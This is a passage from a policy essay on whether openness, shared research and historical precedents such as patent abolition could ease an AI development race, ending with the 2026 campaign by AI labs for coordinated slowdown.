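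| Effect of pooling ideas | No faster for the same effort | Probably faster, because labs repeat less of each other's work |

Pooling research could make takeoff much faster. If three labs combined their findings without any duplication and still spent half their computing power on research, the takeoff period would shrink from 18 months to about 12.5 under Gan's formula. Labs that responded to danger as Gan assumes would cancel this out by choosing to do less research, but those that didn't believe in the danger would complete the takeoff sooner.

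The most important difference between Gan and Bostrom is what happens when one lab slows down. Gan is right if all the research that matters is public, because a careful lab then holds back findings that every other lab depends on. But if a rival can add its own work to the public findings, Bostrom is right. In practice, labs would publish late and leave things out, so Bostrom's assumptions seem more realistic. A weak publication rule could therefore bring in new competitors without removing the reward for beating them.

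Openness could also give everyone dangerous abilities. Bostrom gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but extremely expensive to defend against. Suppose each group able to make it has a 1% chance each year of releasing it, by accident or on purpose. The chance of a release in any year is then 3% with three groups and 63% with a hundred. Developers can't take back a published method or an open-weight model once people have copied it, so the number of groups would only grow.

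Some people hope that having many AI systems would be safer because each would keep the others in check. Bostrom doubts that openness would help much with this. Labs that share code may build very similar systems, which could all have the same flaw.

Bostrom does favour some kinds of openness. Sharing safety techniques seems clearly good to him, provided it doesn't reveal too much about how to build stronger models. Outside experts may be especially useful for safety research, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. If labs could trust each other to share the benefits of advanced AI, losing the race would matter less, so they would have less reason to hurry.

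A lab could publish its work now and stop when AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom thinks openness has fewer drawbacks in the early stages. But if the lab can stop whenever it likes, its rivals have no reason to count on a share of its later discoveries.

### What happened when genes and transistors became free

If openness lowers the reward for research, it might make up for this by helping other people build on the results. The Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all human DNA, is one of the best-documented cases. In February 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to put new DNA sequences online every day. An earlier American policy had allowed researchers six months to release them.

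*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of daily sharing to biologists who studied a tiny worm and had long shared unfinished data to coordinate their work and catch errors. The project's leaders also wanted to stop gene patents from holding up research.

A private company, Celera, joined the race in 1998. Between 2001 and 2003 it sold access to about 1,700 genes, 6% of the total, that it had sequenced before the public project did. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but companies needed a licence for any product based on it. Everyone knew the public project would make all these genes free by 2003.

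Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared Celera's genes with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers about each Celera gene and 2.1 about each of the others. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the rest. Celera's genes might have been less promising to begin with, so Williams also checked whether research on the same gene increased once the gene became freely available, and whether genes that stayed under Celera's control for longer did worse. After these checks, two years of limited access appeared to have reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%, with effects that lasted for most of a decade.

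The world would not necessarily have been better off without Celera. After Celera announced its plan, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credit Celera for this. Williams doesn't try to judge the overall effect, but suggests that paying Celera a lump sum to release its data, as in Kremer's patent buyouts, might have been better.

An American court settlement in 1956 opened far more technology at once. The government had accused the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephone network, of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. To settle the case, Bell agreed to license all of its existing patents free of charge, including patents on the transistor. The 7,820 patents made up 1.3% of all American patents then in force.

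*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared Bell's patents with similar ones owned by other companies. It used citations in later patents to measure how much other inventors built on each one. Over the next five years, this follow-on invention rose by 17% overall, by 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, and by only about 6% among large, old companies. The new patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money.

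Free patents didn't help anyone compete with Bell in its own industry, because Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. The 2020 version of the study by Watzinger and colleagues found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

Computing power could protect the leading AI labs from new rivals, as the telephone network protected Bell. A start-up that can read a frontier lab's methods still can't train a frontier model without a very large data centre. If the Bell case is a good guide, open publication would help people apply AI in fields the leading labs don't dominate, but would do much less to create rivals to those labs. This would make Bostrom's fear of many new competitors less serious, though only while frontier AI needs so much hardware.

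Not every study finds that free access helps. Watzinger and colleagues cite research by Sampat and Williams that found gene patents had no effect on later work. Perhaps patents restrict researchers less than Celera's contracts did.

### Who would pay for research that everybody can use

The Bell case also can't show how much research a company would do if it expected to give its discoveries away. The settlement covered patents Bell already had, and Bell was a monopoly whose regulators let it earn a steady return on its spending. Bell built on its own patents less after 1956, but other companies built on them more, and their increase was larger than Bell's decrease.

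An AI lab's investors have no such guarantee. In the earlier example, they put in $10 billion for a one-in-five chance at a market worth $75 billion. If publication let rivals cut the lab's share of that market below $50 billion, the investors would expect to lose money and would not invest.

Bostrom lists several reasons why companies might still pay for research they had to publish. Copying an idea takes time, so its inventor keeps a short lead. Doing research also makes a company better at understanding everyone else's. Finally, an idea may raise the value of something else the company owns. For example, a mining company benefits from inventing a better way to extract ore even if its competitors copy the method, because it still owns its mines.

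An AI lab with large data centres could publish its methods and still make money by running models for customers. Publication would then reduce the advantage of being first but make size more of an advantage. Bostrom expects openness to shift influence toward people and governments that are already rich, unless a single final idea turns out to matter more than hardware. A society that wanted to stop anyone from getting very rich through AI would also have to address who owns computing power.

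### Free models from China

AI companies used to publish much more than they do now. In 2017 Bostrom described most leading developers as highly open, and researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety.

Chinese developers now make the best open-weight models, including Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in 2026. In *China has all but caught up*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "largely on a par" with the best American models and wrote that American share prices fell partly because of it. He thought it might ruin OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

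So far the damage has been smaller than that. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. In November, Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars, although competition from free models may be one reason it has lowered its prices for customers. Customers evidently still pay for a lead of a few months, and for someone else to run the hardware.

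An open-weight release also isn't the kind of publication Gan has in mind, because a model's parameters don't reveal the training data or the failed experiments that would help a rival build the next model.

Free models could make the leading labs race harder. A free model a few months behind the leader is most like the products of the second and third labs, so it may take more business from them than from the leader. The table applies Gan's formula to three labs, using invented values.

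| | Value of the winner | Value of each loser | Hurdle for a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free model | $4 trillion | $1 trillion | 8.3% |
| Free model mostly hurts the losers | $3 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 10.1% |
| Free model mostly hurts the winner | $2 trillion | $1 trillion | 4.5% |

In the second row, every lab is worth less than before, but the race is more intense because a lab that falls behind has so little left. This seems the more likely result while free models trail the frontier by a few months. If they caught up completely, the winner would have little to sell that customers couldn't get for free, so the reward for being first would shrink.

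### Credit for a proof

Mathematicians publish their proofs for anyone to use, yet AI companies still compete to prove results first. A company can't charge people for using a theorem, but it can advertise its model as the one that solved a famous problem. That credit can help the company attract customers and investors, as it has helped mathematicians get jobs.

The money involved has made disputes over credit more serious. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If researchers believe that a company can take their unfinished ideas, they will share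 less before publication.

Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett describes it in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* as a sign of growing alarm among mathematicians. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to companies using these problems as a benchmark, because "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* that famous problems have served as landmarks because whoever solved one had usually found a new method.

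Terence Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited others to sign, and more than 7,000 people did so within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). One of the responses is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Groups of mathematicians could study an AI's proof, as they already do with human proofs too long for one person to absorb.

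The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed detailed rules in June. A working group spent eight months on it and consulted widely, whereas the medallists wrote theirs in about a week. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, try to find and credit the earlier work behind a result, and give credit only to people. It also criticises companies that announce results in press releases or blog posts, often without a paper that others can check. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

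AI companies haven't adopted the rule about credit. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company and that Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. Mathematicians have some power because a company that wants prestige needs experts to explain why its result matters. But software can now check whether a proof is correct, and investors may be impressed by the solution to a famous problem whatever mathematicians think of the paper.

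### Getting labs to share

The Bermuda rule succeeded largely because of who was paying. The National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together funded 90% of the project's human sequencing. According to Williams, laboratories that broke the rule could expect it to hurt their next grant application. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that Germany, France and Japan, whose policies conflicted with daily release, had to make exceptions to stay in the project. The funders also revised the rules between 1998 and 2003 to protect the credit of scientists who had produced the data but hadn't yet written their papers.

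No funder has the power to make frontier labs publish their methods. Their money comes from investors and customers, who mostly benefit when a lab keeps its methods to itself. A government could require publication from any lab that used public money or public computing centres, but the leading labs could decline both.

Journals can make scientists share because scientists need to publish in them. The Protein Data Bank became so complete partly because journals refused papers from anyone who hadn't uploaded their structures. Some journals now consider a paper for a set period after a rival has published the same result, so scientists lose less by finishing second. AI companies can announce their results without a journal, so neither policy would affect them much.

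Employees have more influence. Bostrom points out that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because published work shows other employers what they can do. Publishing matters especially to talented young people who haven't yet made a name for themselves, and labs compete hard for them. The Leiden Declaration asks companies to let their staff speak openly about company policies. But many employees now own valuable shares in their lab, and would lose a good part of that wealth if the lab gave away the secrets behind its lead. Paying employees in shares has probably weakened what used to be one of the strongest pressures for openness.

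Of these options, only a law can force an unwilling lab to share. Marcus proposes that the United States outlaw closed AI and require every developer to share its parameters, designs and training data with accredited scientists and research organisations. He would combine this with an agreement with China to treat AI as a public good. Limiting access to accredited scientists would keep some dangerous abilities from the general public, but rival labs would gain nothing unless they were accredited too.

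A duty to publish would be easiest to enforce for finished models, since inspectors could check whether a lab had handed over the parameters of a model it was selling. They would find it much harder to tell whether the lab had disclosed everything it learned along the way. Such know-how spreads mainly when researchers change jobs. California already refuses to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, which may do more to spread AI labs' secrets than a duty to publish would.

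## Has any society given up competitive rewards for a technology before?

Several countries have taken away inventors' private rewards in other fields, though none has forced AI labs to give up their secrets. The Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, the Soviet Union replaced ownership of inventions with bonuses and certificates, and the United States banned patents on atomic weapons in 1946. Research continued in all three countries, mostly because people still had something to compete for.

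### Atomic energy without patents

The American government began collecting patent rights to atomic inventions during the Second World War, when it required everyone who worked on the bomb to sign theirs over. According to the law professor Randal Picker (2014), Secretary of War Henry Stimson said that the government held these rights "in a fiduciary sense" and would settle their ownership later.

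Officials worried that inventors might use patents to control the atomic bomb, or that someone abroad might patent it first. The physicist Leo Szilard had already asked for payment for his patent on nuclear chain reactions. The historian Alex Wellerstein told NPR, in a story carried by WVIA (2008), that the government wanted "a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry". The government filed its own patent applications in secret. In *Patenting the bomb* (2008), Wellerstein writes that patents now seem an inadequate way to control such a weapon, but that officials took them seriously because few other rules existed.

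In 1946, Congress banned patents on inventions useful "solely" for making fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium in a bomb) or for using it in a weapon, and revoked existing ones. The ban was in Section 11 of the Atomic Energy Act, which NSA's *Patents and Inventions* (1946) reproduces. Inventors could still patent something with other uses, such as a valve, but they couldn't stop anyone from using it to make fissionable material. They also had to report any atomic invention to the new Atomic Energy Commission.

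The ban was easy to enforce because the government controlled the essential ingredient. Judge J. Skelly Wright (1963) explained in *N. V. Philips' Gloeilampenfabrieken v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* that the Act made the production of fissionable material a government monopoly. Someone with a better bomb design had no legal way to get plutonium and no possible customer except the government.

Congress set up a Patent Compensation Board to deal with inventors' claims. People whose patents it had revoked were entitled to "just compensation". Those who had never had a patent could only ask for an award, which the Atomic Energy Commission could refuse, according to OpenJurist's *Fletcher v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*.

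Some claims were strong. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had discovered in 1934 that slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at causing nuclear reactions, and had patented the method. *Slow Neutrons* traces the long negotiations over this patent, which ended in 1953 when the government settled for $300,000. An inventor named Hobbs designed two valves for the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and the Commission used one of them at all its plants. He had the idea for that valve in 1944 and applied for compensation in 1956, according to court records published by Justia. Other claims were hopeless, such as *Cornell Joel Grossman, D.D.S. v. United States of America*, in which a dentist wanted payment for hydrogen bomb formulas he said he had given the country.

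Such payments came too late, and were too hard to predict, to have motivated much research. Salaries and public budgets provided most of the incentive that patents might have provided. They were enough to produce weapons. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952 and had about 31,000 nuclear warheads by 1967. No American company could get rich by owning a bomb design, but the arms race was as fast as any commercial one because the Soviet Union was building bombs too.

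Nuclear power developed more slowly. The 1946 Act also barred companies from owning reactors, so it's hard to tell how much difference the ban on patents made. To attract private investment, Congress let companies build reactors under licence in 1954 and allowed patents on civilian uses. The Commission could still make the owner of an important patent share it for a reasonable royalty. Under the United States Code's *Compensation, awards, and royalties*, the Commission must set that royalty by considering the Board's advice, how useful and new the invention is, and how much of the research the public paid for.

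Patents alone didn't bring in much private money. The first large privately financed nuclear plant opened in 1960, after Congress had also limited companies' liability for accidents.

The ban on patenting nuclear weapons is still in the United States Code's *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports* (2010), probably because nobody has a strong interest in repealing it. A company can earn money from nuclear weapons by working for the government under contract.

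### Inventors who kept secrets instead

The Dutch abolished patents in 1869 for a very different reason. Supporters of free trade pushed for abolition because patents were monopolies. Under a law of 1817, officials had been able to refuse a patent or set its length, fee and terms case by case, according to Wagenaar's *The patent system of the Netherlands in a Belgian mirror, 1817-1869*. After abolition, anyone in the Netherlands could copy any invention, including foreign ones. Switzerland had no lasting patent law until 1888.

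*How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (Moser, 2003) measures invention in these countries using the catalogues of two world's fairs, because historians can't measure it by counting patents. The catalogues, from London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876, listed almost 33,000 exhibits. Committees in each country chose the exhibits for novelty and usefulness, and accepted fewer than a third of applicants.

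Switzerland, which had almost no patent protection, sent 110 exhibits to London per million inhabitants, more than any country except Belgium. *Patents and Innovation in Economic History* reports that Switzerland also won 47 prizes per million people, more than twice the average. Denmark, which also had almost no patent protection, sent 37 exhibits per million, about the median. Even in Britain, which had patents, inventors had patented only 11% of the exhibits.

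But inventors in countries without patents tended to work in different fields. This table gives Moser's estimates after adjusting for population and income.

| Share of a country's exhibits | No patents | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific instruments, 1851 | 28% | 8% |
| Scientific instruments, 1876 | 19% | 6% |
| Food processing, 1851 | 2% | 4% |
| Food processing, 1876 | About 25% | 16% |

Inventors could easily protect instruments and food by secrecy. Twelve German experts, for example, failed to reproduce a Swiss inventor's watch springs. British inventors patented fewer than a tenth of their exhibits in instruments and in food, compared with almost 39% in manufacturing machinery, which competitors could take apart and copy.

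The Dutch made the clearest switch. Food processing rose from 11% of their exhibits in 1851 to 36% in 1876, after they had abolished patents. Part of this was a general trend, but the share rose by only about 12 percentage points in countries that had patents, half the Dutch increase.

The French inventor of margarine, Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès, explained his process to Dutch manufacturers because he believed his French patent protected him. Two Dutch firms, Jurgens and Van den Bergh, began making margarine in 1871 without needing his permission. Van den Bergh later found a way to make it taste better and kept the method secret. In 1905, Jurgens still couldn't work out the method, despite chemical analysis and attempts to get the information from Van den Bergh's workers.

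Abolishing patents didn't end competition or private profit, but it made some inventors more secretive, which slowed the spread of their ideas. One group of Swiss watchmakers took no apprentices for 17 years to protect a technique.

Moser's evidence is limited because the countries without patents were all small and the main comparison rests on 22 country-level observations. But Donges and Selgert (2021) found a compatible result inside Germany. Prussia granted patents sparingly, and when other German regions adopted its law, their inventors sent more exhibits to world's fairs. Donges and Selgert attribute this to greater competition and a freer flow of knowledge.

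### Why the Dutch and Swiss adopted patents

Copying made new products cheaper. Chachereau reports in *Corriger ce que le système des brevets peut avoir de trop restrictif* that in 1860 a kilogram of the dye fuchsine cost 500 francs in Switzerland and between 1,000 and 1,500 in France. Swiss dye makers could legally copy French, British and German dyes, and Swiss textile printers could buy the copies cheaply, so both groups opposed patents.

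Swiss voters rejected patents in 1882 by 52.5% to 47.5%, partly because they were also voting that day on a very unpopular law that required vaccination. In 1887 a large majority approved a compromise that allowed patents only for inventions that a physical model could represent, which ruled out chemicals. Johann Rudolf Geigy, a member of parliament whose dye company eventually became part of the drug maker Novartis, accepted this wording. Switzerland extended patents to chemistry in 1907.

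Historians disagree about how much foreign pressure mattered. The summary of Penrose's *The Economics of the International Patent System* (1951) emphasises that Germany demanded patent protection during tariff negotiations. Switzerland also risked losing its place in the Paris Union, whose members treated each other's inventors like their own. Swiss inventors were taking out many patents abroad, while foreigners could get none in Switzerland. Chachereau finds that Swiss watchmakers, embroiderers and other manufacturers were the main force behind the 1888 law. Both accounts could be right, because German pressure seems to have mattered most for chemicals. By 1907, some Swiss chemical companies wanted patents too.

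The Netherlands similarly belonged to the Paris Union but offered foreign inventors no patents, which other members resented. The Dutch passed a new patent law in 1910 and granted the first patents under it in 1912, according to RVO's *A Short History of Patents in the Netherlands and Europe*.

Neither country was really outside the patent system, since its inventors could earn patent income abroad and its manufacturers could copy inventions that foreign patents had helped to pay for. A small country could do something similar with AI today by using other countries' open-weight models and published methods. But if every country stopped rewarding AI research, there would be fewer new models and methods to copy.

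### A bonus without ownership

The Soviet government went further and tried to end private ownership of inventions. Lenin's government declared in 1919 that the state could take over any useful invention, with or without the inventor's consent. Patents returned in 1924, mainly to attract foreign investors.

*Spectres of Intellectual Property in the Soviet Union* (Bosse and Dahlin, 2023) describes the system for rewarding inventors that the government introduced in 1931 and kept for most of the Soviet period. The state owned the invention, and the inventor got a certificate and a payment on a fixed scale, based on how much money the invention saved each year. A certificate could also bring better housing, holidays, education or a research job. Soviet citizens could apply for a patent instead, but few did because the fees were high and private business was heavily restricted.

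The Soviet inventors' society had ten million members, and Soviet citizens registered more inventions than people in other industrial countries patented, but many of these were small improvements. During the early campaigns for mass invention, officials preferred minor changes that would raise output quickly. After 1959 they judged inventions mainly by usefulness, and sometimes rejected very original ones because they saw no immediate use for them.

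Soviet factories often left even good inventions unused. The economist Joseph Berliner explains why in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976). Managers' bonuses depended mostly on meeting production targets, and new methods put those targets at risk.

In an invented example, a manager earns a bonus of 40% of salary for meeting this year's target and has a 90% chance of meeting it with the old machinery. Installing a new process would interrupt production and cut that chance to 50%, which would cost the manager an average of 16% of a year's salary. Even if the process worked, planners would probably raise next year's target, so the manager would gain very little.

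A Western manager might also prefer the old machinery, but a competitor could install the new process and take the customers. Berliner called this threat, which Soviet factories rarely faced, an "invisible foot", to go with Adam Smith's invisible hand.

When central planners got rid of rival factories, they also got rid of the main reason for a factory to adopt a new idea. Many socialists had expected planning to produce more innovation. Schroeder, in *The Implementation and Integration of Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies*, recalls the Soviet argument that it would do so by avoiding duplicated research. The argument was reasonable, since economic models of patent races also treat duplication as a waste.

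Soviet economists understood the problem. In 1962, Liberman's *Improve Economic Management and Planning* proposed tying bonuses to profits and letting factories charge more for new products at first. He wanted to bring back some of the market's rewards while keeping central control.

### When the Soviet state wanted something badly

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person in space in 1961. No Soviet engineer could own a rocket company, so a country can do very difficult research without private ownership.

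These projects avoided most of the problems Berliner described. They had first claim on materials and talented people, and the military could refuse equipment that didn't work. Teams of rocket designers competed for the government's support, and successful leaders received medals, money, cars and country houses. Competition with a foreign rival also gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to keep paying.

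State priority didn't always work. Soviet engineers built capable computers in the 1950s, but in the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360 machines. A rocket programme has one customer and a clear test of success, whereas computers improve as thousands of businesses find uses for them. Soviet managers had little reason to look for such uses.

AI has something in common with both. A determined government could direct and pay for a large project like training a frontier model. But using AI well in hospitals, shops and offices depends on decisions by millions of people, and a government that removed their rewards might end up with excellent models that hardly anyone used.

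The certificates lasted until 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Foreign patents had affected Soviet industry long before. In the late 1950s the government sent locomotives to India as aid, found that some parts infringed a British company's Indian patents, and had to pay royalties in scarce foreign currency. The country joined the Paris Union in 1965.

### What replaced the private reward

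| | American atomic weapons | Dutch and Swiss industry | Soviet industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inventors lost | Patents | Patents at home | Ownership and most profits |
| Who controlled the key input | The government | Private companies | The government |
| Rewards abroad | Other governments still wanted the bomb | Patents and profits | Patents and profits |
| Main motive that remained | Security and prestige | Profit from secrecy and copying | Bonuses, plus security and prestige in priority fields |
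| What happened to research | Fast | Continued, but in different fields | Fast in priority fields, slow to spread elsewhere |

Research was fast where a government feared falling behind and could pay for it. New ideas spread slowly where neither a government nor a competitor was pressing for results, as in ordinary Soviet factories. The cases give some support to the claim that breakthroughs don't require private fortunes, but much less to the hope that removing those fortunes would calm a race.

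Suppose a law took away the whole commercial prize, but governments then offered the winning lab contracts and prestige worth half as much. In Gan's race model, the hurdle for a month's delay would fall from 8.3% to 5.8%. It would fall to 0.75% if nothing replaced the prize, and wouldn't fall at all if governments valued winning as much as investors do now.

### Chips are easier to control than ideas

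Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A few governments acting together could therefore control new supplies, much as the American government controlled fissionable material.

But in 1946 the government already owned the plants that made fissionable material, and hardly anyone else had a use for the material. Private companies own huge numbers of AI chips and use them for harmless work. The wording of the 1946 ban would also be hard to adapt, because almost nothing in AI is useful solely for building a dangerous model, the way a bomb design is useful solely for weapons. The rule for Hobbs's valves would fit AI better, because the government restricted only one use of the invention.

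A ban on AI patents would achieve very little, since labs, like the Dutch margarine makers, already depend mostly on secrecy. To remove the labs' reward, a government would have to limit what they earn from customers or investors, and none of the three precedents shows a democracy doing that to a large existing industry. Congress took atomic energy out of private hands before there was much of an industry to oppose it.

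Ideas also spread faster in AI. Spies gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the American bomb, but Soviet scientists still had to find uranium and build reactors, and they didn't test a bomb until 1949. A researcher who takes a training method to another lab may be able to use it within weeks, because the new employer already has the chips. Controlling chips could keep out newcomers but would do less to stop existing labs from catching up with each other.

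### Did anyone really stop competing?

A sceptic could say that none of these societies gave up competition. The Dutch and Swiss were copying other countries' inventions, the Americans were trying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders wanted to overtake the West.

A society can limit private rewards for invention and still encourage competition. Dutch opponents of patents wanted more competition. Making patents free to use can also encourage invention, as it did after the Bell settlement of 1956. American officials had removed the private reward for designing bombs but still thought that rivalry produced better ones, and in 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore partly to compete with Los Alamos.

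The United States gave up one kind of competition in 1946, when it barred companies from patenting nuclear weapons and selling them to the highest bidder. It has kept the ban for 80 years under changing governments. The ban was unusually easy to keep because the government was the only lawful customer and wanted the weapons for itself. AI labs, by contrast, have millions of customers who would notice if the products stopped improving.

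## Who would have to take part for restraint to hold?

A society that stops rewarding a technology may leave the reward for somebody else. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge raised this objection in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay about machines more intelligent than people. He argued that the economic and military advantages of automation are so large that a law or custom against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected this to be true even if every government were terrified of the result.

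AI companies make the same argument about each other.

### If one company slows down alone

In Gan's model of three racing labs, suppose one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three and devotes only 0.06% of its computing power to research. Its rivals then cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that would result if a common rule made all three labs do the same. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar fraction. If one lab cuts its research share to 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

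Vinge's objection is too strong here, because one lab's restraint does some good. But by Gan's formulas, that lab's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. Even after allowing for the smaller chance of catastrophe, the lab's average value falls by about a fifth while each rival's more than doubles, so no board of directors would choose restraint for commercial reasons.

The rivals slow down because each now has a one-in-two chance of winning instead of one in three, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. This depends on the prize being large. If it were worth less than a losing lab, the rivals would speed up instead.

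The table extends Gan's calculation to two careful labs.

| Labs that slow to the best joint pace | Research share of the others | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One | 35% | 57% |
| Two | About 4% | About 17% |
| All three | | 6% |

A second lab slowing down makes much more difference than the first. Once two labs have slowed down, the third has about an 86% chance of winning even at a gentle pace, so it gains little by hurrying. A rule could therefore achieve most of its benefit without covering every leading lab, provided that no new lab took the place of those that slowed down. However, each lab would like to be the one left out.

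### When rivals would hold back without a rule

Labs in Gan's model choose a research share once and never react to each other, but real labs can watch their rivals and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, allows for this by modeling two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

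Suppose, as an invented example, that a year of full-speed research raises a firm's profit by 30% and lowers its rival's by 20%, and that safety knowledge advances half as fast as full-speed research.

- If both firms race, each one's profit grows by about 10% a year.
- If both keep pace with safety knowledge, it grows by about 5%.
- If one keeps pace with safety while the other races, the careful firm's profit shrinks by about 5%.

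Each firm loses five percentage points of growth if it holds back with the others and 15 if it holds back alone. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is the same however far capability gets ahead, these two losses determine what happens.

| Yearly risk of disaster when capability is ahead of safety | Stable outcome between evenly matched firms |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both race |
| 5% to 15% | Both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects |
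| Above 15% | Both hold back |

When the risk is in the middle range, both firms would be better off holding back, but neither wants to do it alone. They can keep holding back if each expects the other to match its restraint but to respond to racing by racing again. Talking is most useful in this range because a public promise might change what each firm expects. The promise wouldn't last if the risk were lower, and the firms could do without it if the risk were higher.

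Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If rivals see a model only when a firm releases it, the firm can race unnoticed until then and build a lasting lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint in the middle range survives only if the delay before rivals notice is short enough. In the example, with future profits discounted by 15% a year, firms could tolerate a delay of up to one year at a 6% yearly risk and almost six years at a 10% risk. If everything happened five times as fast, these limits would be a fifth as long, and at the 6% risk a firm that hid its models for three months could end the restraint.

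Outside evaluators working inside a lab could help even without the power to stop anything, because they would shorten the time the lab could race in secret.

If AI is already far ahead of safety knowledge, the leading firm in the model may keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh also consider only two firms, and with more firms it would be harder to know who had cheated. But their model is a reason to think Gan is too pessimistic about voluntary restraint, at least between labs that can see what the others are doing.

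### The campaign of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone.

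Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the statement's signatories mainly asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had helped with the wording.

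Amodei went further in September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists its three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access to their work. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety together.

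Altman quickly promised to match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains the Grok models, also agreed. This is roughly how restraint begins in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, although the companies promised access for evaluators rather than a particular speed.

The government was much less enthusiastic. On September 13, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He conceded that some guardrails were possible.

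David Sacks, who chairs the President's science advisers and was the White House's AI chief until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him saying the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He also accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

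But antitrust law might punish rivals for agreeing not to build something. On September 18 four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI, for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements, not leaked documents, and doesn't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. Amodei had written that some conversations would need a waiver, Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief had confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

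On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President. Each promised internal safety controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. As Gan notes, the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Its auditors might still make a limit easier to introduce later if they can see how fast each lab is moving.

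In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed in November that Congress write a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the design of its successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

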